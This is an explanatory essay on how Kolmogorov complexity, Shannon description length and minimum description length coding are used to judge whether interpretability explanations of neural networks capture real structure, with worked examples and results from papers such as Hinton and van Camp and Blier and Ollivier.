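# Kolmogorov complexity, Shannon description length and Bayesian likelihood as measures of structure in explanations of neural networks

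## What does it mean to say that structure is a short description?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It stores a large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. The program writes the input as a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a simple function (one common choice replaces every negative number with zero), and repeats the last two steps layer after layer until it reaches an output. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with the input, but the weights don't. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

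The people who train a network can inspect all of it and still not know how it works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) studies a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which is small by current standards. Anyone with a copy can read every weight, run any input and change any number midway through the computation, but a list of 67 million numbers does not show how the model closes a bracket or chooses between "his" and "her". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts and procedures inside trained networks that produce their outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to naturalists who can observe a creature exactly and repeat their experiments perfectly, but do not understand it.

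*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Researchers still need a way to tell whether a proposed explanation has found something in the network or merely sounds plausible, and many judge explanations by their length. On this view, a network has structure if a short description can replace the long list of numbers that defines it.

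### Bits, codes and two strings

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and one binary digit, 0 or 1, can carry it. A code is a rule for turning messages into strings of bits so that a receiver who knows the rule can recover each message exactly. The description length of a message is the number of bits it takes up in a given code.

Take two strings of thirty digits:

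001001001001001001001001001001

110100011011100101000111101001

A sender can transmit either string uncompressed, by copying it digit by digit, which takes thirty bits. The sender could also describe the upper string as "001 ten times", but this saves nothing at such a short length, because ordinary computer text uses eight bits per character. The description does save space when the string is much longer. For three million digits with the same pattern, "001 a million times" takes nineteen characters, or 152 bits. For three million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no message much shorter than the tosses themselves.

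There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) messages of under n−10 bits, and each message can stand for only one string. So no code can shorten even one in a thousand of these strings by more than ten bits. Because compressible strings are so rare, shortening a string by many bits is strong evidence that something other than chance produced it.

### From prediction to real patterns

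The link between short descriptions and explanation began with a problem about prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) asked how to continue a very long sequence of symbols. He thought almost every problem of learning from experience could be put in this form. One of his models gives each sequence a prior probability, which is higher when shorter inputs make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print the sequence. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he had the idea of measuring complexity by program length before the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who came to it from information theory and the study of randomness and after whom the measure is now named.

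Gregory Chaitin used program length to give a general account of understanding. *On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin, 2002) traces the idea to Leibniz, who remarked in 1686 that some rule will fit any arrangement of facts if the rule can be as complicated as one likes. Hermann Weyl concluded in 1932 that the notion of a law is empty if laws can be arbitrarily complex. Chaitin addressed this problem by treating a theory as a program and the facts as its output. There is always a program about as long as the facts, because a program can contain the facts verbatim and print them, but such a program explains nothing. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it accounts for. *Epistemology as Information Theory* (Chaitin, 2005) summarizes this as "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" Chaitin deliberately ignored running time, so a theory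 that needs a century to yield a prediction ranks equally with a fast one of the same length, though someone who has to use the theory may prefer the fast one.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, approached the question of whether beliefs are real by asking when any pattern is real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) shows six frames of 900 dots, each with ten rows of ninety. One program generated all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes black bars, and adding random noise. Some frames have little noise, and one has so much that the bars can't be seen. Sending a frame dot by dot, as what Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise has a shorter description, which states the rule for the bars and then lists the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map", whether or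 not anyone ever thinks of it. The pattern is therefore still in the data even if a noisy frame is rewritten in a notation where no person can see the bars.

Dennett argues that naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because the code has to work for every possible frame, and giving each 900-dot frame its own name takes names 900 bits long.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule for the bars takes 50 bits to state and each exception takes 10, enough to point to one dot among 900. A frame with nine stray dots then takes 140 bits. If a quarter of the dots are stray, the 225 exceptions take 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to record every dot directly, and the pattern seems to have disappeared. But a code that handles the dots in long blocks can use, on average, about 0.4 bits for each dot that obeys the rule and 2 bits for each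 stray. It marks all the strays in roughly 730 bits, so the total with the rule is 780, still under 900. Failure to compress something is therefore weak evidence that it has no structure, since a better code may reveal a pattern. When half the dots are stray, no code helps, and stating the rule only adds to the total.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that structure is a short description can mean at least three things, and people who agree with it may accept only one of them.

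Saying that structure is a short description can mean that the amount of structure in a thing is the number of bits its shortest description saves. The frame with nine stray dots has 760 bits of structure if no description is shorter than the 140-bit one. We can then rank things by how much structure they have. But the amount does not show what the structure is, since the shortest descriptions of a frame of bars and a frame of chequers might save exactly the same number of bits.

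Saying that structure is a short description can also be a claim about content, meaning that the structure is whatever the short description states, here a row of black bars ten dots wide. Someone who wants to know how a network works usually wants to know this content. But several descriptions may be shorter than the bit map. Dennett accepts this and counts each as a description of a real pattern, but a researcher who speaks of *the* structure of a network needs one of them to be clearly shorter than the rest, or all of them to be similar.

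Finally, the idea that structure is a short description can be a rule for comparing explanations. The better explanation is the one with the shorter total, counting both the bits that state the explanation and the bits that state whatever it leaves unexplained. Applying this rule does not require knowing the best possible description. Dennett imagines Jones, who sees plain bars and a lot of noise, and Brown, who has found a regularity in the noise and so uses a longer rule with fewer errors. Adding up the bits would settle which of them has the better explanation, but Dennett declines to settle it that way. He points out that both men can bet on the next dot and get rich, and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation is practical. One can therefore accept his test for whether a pattern is real and still reject total length as the way to choose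 between rival accounts of it.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. But it argues that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's further view that a simple high-level model is a compressed record of a system's fine-grained behaviour. Interpretability researchers take much the same view as Dennett whenever they offer a short account of a large network.

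### The claim in interpretability research

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that structure is "compressibility", meaning that a system has structure when describing the process behind the observations takes fewer bits than recording the observations themselves. Their example is an idealised pendulum, where an equation and the starting conditions replace any number of recorded positions. They argue that neural networks also acquire structure, because training data come from a world with regularities and a network handles new inputs to the extent that it has learned those regularities. A good explanation of a network should therefore show what it has learned.

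*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) addresses the objection that a network's matrices already spell out every step it takes, so the network is its own algorithm and there is nothing further to find. The paper requires more: a network has an algorithm, in the sense that matters for explanation, only if what it computes has a much shorter description, and a function fixed in advance sets how much shorter. A counting argument like the one for strings shows that most sufficiently large programs have no such description. Trained networks may still have one, because training does not pick programs at random. But somebody has to find the short description, or give evidence for it, before calling a network structured.

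Some interpretability research also compares explanations by description length. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, as a way of sending activations to a receiver in few bits. Other things being equal, it prefers the more concise explanation. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues hold that structure is "fundamentally linked to compressibility". They start from the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections for its errors. In ordinary statistics these two terms trade off because the data are noisy, but a network is fully known, so they first fix a limit on error and then look for the least complex explanation within it.

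Compression does not always bring understanding, as defenders of the view acknowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a zip file need not help anyone understand the document inside it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that the zip program does exploit real structure, but only shallow structure, such as relations among the words instead of the subject they are about. It calls compression "promiscuous" because very different structures can shorten the same data. This reply preserves the claim about amount, since saving bits still implies some regularity, but it weakens the claim about content, because the regularity may not be the one the researcher wanted. Even a correct and very short description can be hard to use. Nicod's axiom, a single formula from which all of propositional logic follows, is far harder for an ordinary reasoner to understand than the longer sets of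 axioms it can replace.

### Which measure, and a description of what?

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two research teams who analysed the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid. The paper's criteria for choosing between such explanations include the three measures used in most of the argument about short descriptions. Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed universal computer. Shannon description length is the number of bits an ideal code needs for something, given a model of how probable each possibility is. Bayesian likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observed data.

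Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently. They also combine the measures. One of their scores subtracts an explanation's complexity from its log-likelihood, so a better fit to the data raises the score and a longer explanation lowers it.

These measures can be applied to four things in a neural network: its weights, which are one fixed list of numbers; its activations, which differ for every input; its computation, the steps that lead from input to output; and its behaviour, the mapping from inputs to outputs. The last two are easy to confuse because programs can behave identically while computing differently. For example, one program might add three-digit numbers by carrying from column to column, and another might look up each sum in a table of a million entries. A short rule for addition describes the behaviour of both programs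 but the computation of only the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match.

A short description of one object need not yield a short description of another. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions but differ in what they describe. Their own method, a form of parameter decomposition, splits the weights into simple pieces and tries to use as few of them as possible on each input. Their goal is a short description of the computation, and they treat the description length of the weights in use as a proxy for it. Nobody yet has a principled, general measure of how simple the computation done by one piece is.

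## What does Kolmogorov complexity measure?

Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x) for a string x, counts the bits in the shortest program that prints x and then stops, including any data inside the program. It is the most general of the three measures because any computer program can serve as a description.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives typical examples. A string of 10,000 ones has a very low K, because the program needs only a loop and the number 10,000, which fits in fourteen bits. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but their K is also low because a short program can compute them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a K of about a million bits. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, K is almost certainly about 469,000 bits.

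The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If x is a random million-bit number and y is three times x, then K(x) and K(y) are each about a million bits, but K(y|x) is tiny because the program only has to multiply x by three. Likewise, the conditional complexity of a network given an explanation is the number of extra bits needed to rebuild the network exactly from the explanation.

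The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. Addition has a low K(f) even though it applies to infinitely many pairs of numbers. When outputs are real numbers, the program must compute them to any requested precision. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this complication by treating a network's outputs as fractions, since networks in practice compute with finite precision.

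### Does the choice of computer matter?

The length of the shortest program for a string x, K(x), depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose p is the shortest Java program that prints x. A Java interpreter written in LISP, followed by p, is a LISP program that prints x, so K(x) in LISP is at most K(x) in Java plus the length of the interpreter. A LISP interpreter written in Java gives the corresponding bound with the languages swapped. The two values therefore differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

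The theorem puts no limit on the size of C. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). But unreasonable languages also exist, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any sequence there is some machine on which it has the lowest possible complexity. One can build such a machine to print the sequence in response to a one-bit program.

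A few hundred bits hardly matter for a network with 67 million weights, but they can matter a great deal for an explanation of one small behaviour. If a model's rule for choosing between "his" and "her" takes 300 bits to state and a rival rule takes 350, a change of language can reverse their order. The order is guaranteed to hold only when the gap is larger than 2C, because the change may lengthen the shorter description by C and shorten the longer one by C. Shaw and colleagues give a similar warning about their own guarantees, which hold up to an additive constant that becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex.

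### Most strings have no short program, and nobody can prove it of a particular one

The counting argument for codes also applies to programs, because programs are strings of bits. The fraction of n-bit strings with K below n−k is therefore less than 2^(−k). K also has an upper limit, since a program can contain x and print it. Such a program has to mark where x ends, for example by giving its length first, which takes about forty bits when x is a million bits long. So nearly every string has a K close to its length.

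No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, we could use it to write another program that goes through all strings in order, computes the K of each and prints the first whose K is at least m. The length of this second program would be a fixed number of bits, c, plus at most about 2 log2 m bits to write down m. If c is 10,000 and m is 20,000, the program takes about 10,030 bits. But it prints a string whose shortest program has at least 20,000 bits, which is a contradiction. The argument resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest whole number that no phrase of under twenty words describes", a twelve-word phrase that seems to describe that number.

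Chaitin turned this into a limit on proof. His argument replaces the program that computes K with one that searches through every proof in a formal system until it finds one showing that a specific string has a K above m, and then prints that string. For large m, the same contradiction follows. So each consistent formal system has a limit L, and cannot prove that any specific string has a K above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) puts L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. Nobody can therefore prove that the weights of a particular large network need, say, a million bits, although almost every million-bit string needs about that many.

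Upper bounds are easier to find. K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x. A compressed file together with its decompressor is such a program, so every lossless compressor gives an upper bound, though perhaps a loose one. As of September 2026, *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip shrinks one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, and the best program on a public benchmark shrinks it to about 97, with the size of each program included. Using gzip alone would therefore overestimate the K of that text at least threefold.

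In principle, a computer could run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and keep track of the shortest one that has printed x and stopped. The length of that program would eventually reach K(x), but in general nobody could tell when it had, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x and stop.

### A random string has the highest K

K is highest for random strings, such as the results of coin tosses, whereas a measure of interesting structure should be low for both simple and random objects. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, illustrate the difference with cream poured into coffee. At the start the cream lies on top of the coffee, and at the end the two are evenly mixed. Both states are easy to describe, although listing the position of every particle in the mixed state would take a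 great many bits. The interesting patterns appear while the cream and coffee are mixing.

Counting the bits saved, n − K(x), does not solve this. Sequences of coin tosses correctly score about zero, but the highest scores go to strings such as a million ones, whose whole pattern can be described in a few words. The number of bits saved measures how far a string departs from randomness, and a very simple rule can produce a very large departure.

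### Separating the pattern from the noise

To fix this problem, Kolmogorov proposed in the 1970s splitting the shortest description into a part for the pattern and a part for the noise. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example of astronomical observations, one part states the law of gravity and the settings of the observed system, and the other lists the measurement errors.

In the simplest version, a model of x is a set S of strings that includes x. The model part is a program that lists the members of S, and it takes K(S) bits. The noise part gives the position of x in that list, which takes log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The total can never be shorter than K(x), apart from a constant. Take a string of a million digits with a 0 in every odd position and coin tosses in all the others. Here are three models of it, with rounded figures:

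| Model | Model part (bits) | Noise part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of a million digits | very few | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All strings of a million digits with 0 in every odd position | very few | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| This string alone | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

The model that allows every string leaves out the rule about odd positions. The model that contains only this string reaches the shortest total, but it includes the coin tosses in the pattern. We therefore choose the model with the smallest model part among those that reach the shortest total. Here that model is the set of strings with zeros in the odd positions, and its short program encodes exactly the rule we put in.

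The size of that smallest model part is the string's sophistication, a term Koppel introduced in 1988. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes him describing it as the minimal amount of "planning" that must have gone into producing the string. A string of random coin tosses has a sophistication near zero, because the set of all strings is a good enough model of it. A string of a million ones also scores near zero, so the measure is low for both very simple and random strings, as the coffee example requires.

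Kolmogorov's structure function shows how the split changes as the model is allowed to grow. For a budget of α bits,

h(α) = the smallest log2 |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For the example string, h(α) stays near a million while the budget is too small to state the rule about odd positions, and falls to 500,000 once the budget is large enough. After that it falls by only one bit for each extra bit of budget, because the model can improve only by encoding individual coin tosses. The sophistication is, up to a constant, the smallest budget at which this one-for-one decline begins. Grünwald and Vitányi compare the model part to a message that a picture shows rain. The receiver can draw the drops at random and still get a picture with all the properties that matter.

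Aaronson and colleagues point out that the definition of sophistication needs a tolerance for how far a model's total description length may exceed the shortest, and that slightly increasing this tolerance can make the sophistication of some strings fall from nearly their full length to almost nothing. Adding the tolerance to the score fixes this problem. But sophistication is also uncomputable, and it is harder to approximate than K because one has to search for both the best model and the best way to pick out x given that model.

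A deeper problem is that when a short program with access to coin tosses produces x, x almost always has low sophistication, because the outputs about as probable as x form a set that takes few bits to describe. The swirls of cream in a simulated coffee cup therefore have low sophistication, however intricate they look. Finzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without any human games. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short to state, so by these measures its weights contain almost no information. They consider that conclusion plainly wrong and trace it to the assumption of unlimited computing time. Their own measure, epiplexity, is the number of bits in the model part of the shortest two-part description whose programs run within a time limit. Epiplexity depends on that limit, so the same data can have more or less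 structure for observers with different limits.

### The weights and the function they compute

For a network, K can measure the complexity of the list of weights, w, or of the function from inputs to outputs, f. Without compression, n weights of q bits each take up nq bits, and K(w) can exceed that only by a small overhead. At 32 bits per weight, the 67-million-weight language model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues takes up about 2.1 billion bits uncompressed.

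K(f) is at most K(w) plus a constant for the code that runs the network, because a program can reconstruct the weights and then run the network on any input. But K(w) can be large even when f is very simple. For example, adding a unit with 10,000 random incoming weights and all outgoing weights set to zero leaves f unchanged but raises K(w) by about 320,000 bits.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates K(f) to the smallest weight norm of any network that computes f. The theorem covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that apply the same layer in a loop and store each weight at a fixed precision. The weight norm is the sum of the sizes of the weights, each raised to a fixed power. Measured in units set by the smallest non-zero weight allowed, the minimum norm approaches K(f) / log2 K(f) as K(f) grows. If K(f) is a million bits,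 the formula gives about 50,000, so the network with the smallest norm has at most roughly that many non-zero weights. The logarithm arises because a weight's value holds a fixed number of bits, but its position among the other weights holds more bits as the network grows. A trained network's norm may be far above the minimum, so it can't be used to calculate K(f).

Other work applies Kolmogorov complexity to the weights directly. Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, build a network's weights from a small set of reusable blocks. With k blocks of s weights each, q bits per weight and m places to fill, K(w) is at most ksq + m⌈log2 k⌉ bits plus a constant. For a million 32-bit weights, 256 blocks of four weights would cut the bound from 32 million bits to about two million. They report little or no loss of performance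 from such constraints.

They also compared 200 ordinary trained networks with their random starting points and estimated that training lowers the complexity of the weights. Their estimator relies on the fact that randomly chosen programs print simple strings more often than complicated ones, and it adds little to its estimate when a block repeats. The result suggests that trained weights contain regularities that the starting weights lack, but it doesn't show that K(w) itself fell. Random starting weights normally come from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. Their true K is therefore tiny, which the estimator misses because it can detect repetition but not the generator. Training almost certainly raises K, because the weights then depend on the data as well.

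### Do networks have succinct algorithms?

*Mathematical Informatics* applies these ideas to the network as a program, including its weights and its steps. The paper defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of steps, each labelled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if replacing every label with some piece of code can produce that program. A single program can therefore implement many algorithms. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly takes a remainder, and a more detailed version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the detailed version also implements the less detailed one, but a program that finds remainders in a different way implements only the less detailed one.

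*Mathematical Informatics* requires a much shorter description, and makes this precise with a size limit f, a function for which f(n)/n shrinks to zero as n grows. A program P has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)). The paper leaves the choice of f open. If f is the square root, a program of size two billion must implement an algorithm of size about 45,000 or less to qualify. The paper regards having such an algorithm as a "strong intensional form of explainability", where "intensional" means that it concerns how the network computes and not only which outputs it gives.

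The share of programs that meet this condition tends to zero as programs grow. If a fixed procedure turns each algorithm into a program, a succinct algorithm is a short description of that program. There are fewer than 2^(f(n)+1) algorithms of up to f(n) bits, but 2^n programs of n bits. If f(n) is the square root of n, at most about 2^45,000 of the 2^2,000,000,000 programs of two billion bits can meet the condition. Rao (2025) uses the same kind of count, for functions of low K, in the argument of *The Limits of AI Explainability*.

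Without the fixed procedure, a diagram with one step labelled "run the network" would be a tiny algorithm that every network implements. So whether a network has a succinct algorithm depends partly on which operations may count as a single step, and the definition does not specify which.

The paper applies the counting result only to "generic parameter configurations", which training doesn't produce. AlphaZero's weights come from a short training recipe, so they are among the few compressible configurations whenever the recipe, including its random seed, takes fewer bits than the weights. For a language model, the recipe includes the training text, which can be longer than the weights. In that case, this argument gives no useful bound on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity.

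Even when the argument works, it does not supply a succinct algorithm. A program that repeats AlphaZero's training prints the weights, but the trained network does not repeat that training when it chooses a move. The weights can therefore have a low K even though nobody has found a short description of the steps the network takes. Nobody can rule out a succinct algorithm for a particular large network by proving that its K is high, either, because Chaitin's limit prevents such proofs beyond a few thousand bits.

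## How does Shannon's description length score an explanation?

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, because it allows any program as a description. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory offers a narrower measure that people can calculate. A sender and a receiver agree on a probability model, and the length of a message depends only on how probable the message is under that model. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains that some regular data will not get shorter, because the agreed model cannot express their regularity.

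### Why an outcome of probability p costs −log2 p bits

Suppose a network answers one kind of question with one of four words, and a sender wants to transmit a long list of its answers. The sender gives each word its own string of bits, called a codeword. The receiver must be able to tell where one codeword stops and the next starts, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. A code that meets this condition is called a prefix code. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0.

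Short codewords are scarce. Once the sender has used 0, no other codeword can begin with 0, which removes half of all bit strings. The codeword 10 removes another quarter, and in general a codeword of L bits takes up a share of 2^(−L). The shares cannot overlap, so they add up to at most 1:

2^(−L1) + 2^(−L2) + 2^(−L3) + … ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies it, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

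Probabilities are also shares that add up to 1, so an outcome of probability p can be given a share of exactly p by setting 2^(−L) = p, which means L = −log2 p. An outcome with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Most probabilities give fractional lengths, but if a sender codes a long sequence as a single unit, rounding adds at most one bit in total. Conversely, a codeword of L bits implies a probability of 2^(−L).

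The second column of the table gives the true frequencies of the four answers. The other columns give the code lengths, in bits, that follow from three explanations of the network. One has the frequencies right, one treats all four answers as equally likely, and one ranks them in reverse order.

| Answer | True frequency | Right frequencies | All equally likely | Order backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
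| A | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average bits per answer | | 1.75 | 2 | 2.625 |

The average under the right frequencies is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log2 p. No prefix code has a lower average. The other two explanations cost 0.25 and 0.875 bits more per answer. This extra cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the true probabilities p to the explanation's probabilities q:

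KL(p‖q) = Σ p log2(p/q)

For the backwards explanation, the sum is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 − 1/8 × 1 − 1/8 × 2 = 0.875. The divergence can't be negative. It is minus the average of log2(q/p), and an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. That average is at most the sum of the q's, which is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or less.

Across a thousand answers, the backwards explanation adds about 875 bits to the code length. Overconfidence can add far more. If an explanation gives D a probability of zero, its code length becomes infinite the first time the network answers D. If it gives D a probability of 1% instead, each D adds only 6.6 bits. To get a finite score, an explanation must give some probability to the answers the network gives when the explanation fails.

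As Hurwitz and colleagues describe, any system that predicts the next symbol can be used as a compressor in this way. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for language models and image classifiers, is the code length of the correct answers under the network's predictions.

### Paying for the model as well as the data

So far the receiver has had the probabilities for free. A sender who worked them out from the data has to transmit them too, and the natural way is a two-part code:

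total length = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, and L(D|M) = −log2 P(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data D given the model. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total, L(M) + L(D|M). Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, partly inspired by Kolmogorov's work. Chris Wallace began developing a similar method, minimum message length, ten years earlier.

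A sequence of 10,000 binary digits with four times as many 0s as 1s, but otherwise random, takes 10,000 bits to copy. Under a model that gives each digit a one-in-five chance of being 1, it takes about 0.72 bits per digit, or 7,219 bits in all. Stating the model takes about 13 more, enough to pick out one of the 10,001 possible counts of 1s. A richer model, in which the chance of a 1 depends on the previous ten digits, has 1,024 separate probabilities, which take about 13,600 bits to state at the same precision. It saves only a few hundred bits on the data, by fitting chance patterns.

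Even 13 bits is too many for the simple model, because 10,000 digits aren't enough to estimate the frequency to one part in 10,000. A precision of about one part in 100 is enough, and takes half as many bits. The same reasoning gives the standard rule that, in well-behaved statistical models, k parameters fitted to n observations take about (k/2) log2 n bits. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that a parameter that can take any real value has no code length until somebody fixes its precision, which is also true of parameters in neural networks.

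The data part of the total has only one reasonable definition, but the model part has many. Grünwald notes that the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and a short one in another, so the choice between hypotheses may become arbitrary. The sender must at least fix the code before seeing the data, just as Dennett's code had to work for every possible frame. With a fixed code and enough data, the two-part method finds the true source for many families of models, but it isn't guaranteed to choose well from a small sample.

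Rissanen later removed the separate model part and instead penalized a whole family of models for its flexibility. To compute the penalty, one finds the probability that the best-fitting member of the family gives to each data set that could have occurred, adds these probabilities, and takes the logarithm of the sum. Grünwald illustrates this with Stevens's and Fechner's formulas for how bright a light of a given intensity looks, each with two adjustable numbers. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt drew samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to them. Stevens's formula fitted better in 67% of the trials, although Fechner's had produced the data. Stevens's formula can match more patterns, so it gets a larger penalty, whereas counting parameters would have scored the two as equally complex. For a large neural network, the sum is far beyond what anyone can compute.

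### What does a weight cost?

A two-part code for a network sends the weights first and then the network's errors. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp looked for a way to send the weights in fewer bits. Many weights can be slightly off without much effect on the outputs, so stating them all precisely wastes bits.

Their training procedure gives each weight a bell curve Q, with a centre and a spread, instead of a single value. The sender uses a supply of random bits to draw an exact value from Q and transmits it with a code based on another bell curve, P, which both sides know. This takes many bits. But once the receiver has the weights and the corrections for the network's errors, it can rerun the training, recover Q and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried some other message,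 so they are subtracted from the weight's description length, leaving KL(Q‖P). *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this "bits back" argument to Wallace in 1990.

Suppose P has its centre at 0 and a spread of 1, and the weight is also centred at 0. Describing the weight takes about 9.2 bits if it must have a spread as small as 0.001, but less than half a bit if the spread can be 0.5. A weight whose value makes no difference can keep the curve P and adds no bits. The 10,000 random incoming weights of the unit with no effect on the output, which raised K(w) by about 320,000 bits, would therefore add nothing here.

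Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a network that predicted how effective a peptide molecule is from 128 numbers describing it. The network had 521 weights but only 105 training examples. Its error was measured on 420 other molecules, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. The error was 0.967 without a penalty on information in the weights and 0.286 with it. The best simple penalty on large weights reached 0.317, so most of the gain came from having some penalty on the weights.

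However, the shortest total description came from a useless network whose weights were all equal and negative, except for one that set the output to the average of the training answers. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" either for the MDL principle or for their way of describing weights. There is some reason to suspect their way of describing weights, because it treats the noise in each weight as independent and so overestimates the description length when errors in different weights can offset each other. To avoid the useless network, they counted only 5% of the weights' description length at first and raised this to 100% in steps.

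### Sending the labels without sending the weights

*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) extended this approach, now usually called the variational code, to most types of network. The main alternative is the prequential code, which Rissanen brought into MDL in 1984. It encodes each item using a model fitted to the items before it, so it has no separate model part.

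For a sequence of binary digits, one simple rule sets the probability that the next digit is 1 to (1s so far + 1) / (digits so far + 2). The first digit takes one bit. If it is a 1, another 1 takes 0.58 bits, the next takes 0.42, and so on. A hundred 1s in a row take log2 101, or about 6.7 bits. A receiver who knew in advance that every digit was 1 would need no bits, so the 6.7 bits come from having to learn the pattern.

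With a network, the sender and the receiver both have the inputs, such as a set of images, but only the sender has the correct labels. They agree on the network's design, its starting weights, the training procedure and the random seed. The sender transmits a first small block of labels as if all labels were equally likely. Both sides train the network on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to code the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the sender has transmitted all the labels. The receiver can then train the same final network as the sender without receiving any weights. This description length leaves out the training recipe itself. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) suggests the length of its source code, with all the supporting software, as an upper limit on the recipe's length.

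*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares these codes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the description length of the training labels under each code, in thousands of bits. The two-part figures come from earlier work and are lower limits, because they count only the weights.

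| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Different rows often use different networks, but on CIFAR-10 the uncompressed network and the prequential one both classify about 93% of new images correctly. The two-part description of the labels, which uses the uncompressed network, takes over nine thousand times as many bits as the prequential description. It is far longer than the plain list of labels, while the prequential description is about a quarter as long as the list.

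The variational results surprised Blier and Ollivier because variational training directly minimises this code length, yet the prequential code was about half as long on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST. The best variational networks were also small, and the one for CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 67% of new images correctly. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may be imperfect, or that independent bell curves may describe the possible weights badly. They tried several choices for the agreed curve P, got similar results, and left the cause as an open problem. In theory, a two-part code that uses the standard (k/2) log2 n bits for k weights and n examples should be nearly the same length as the prequential code for large samples, but only under assumptions that don't hold for neural networks. With about 13 million weights and 50,000 images, that term would be roughly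 100 million bits.

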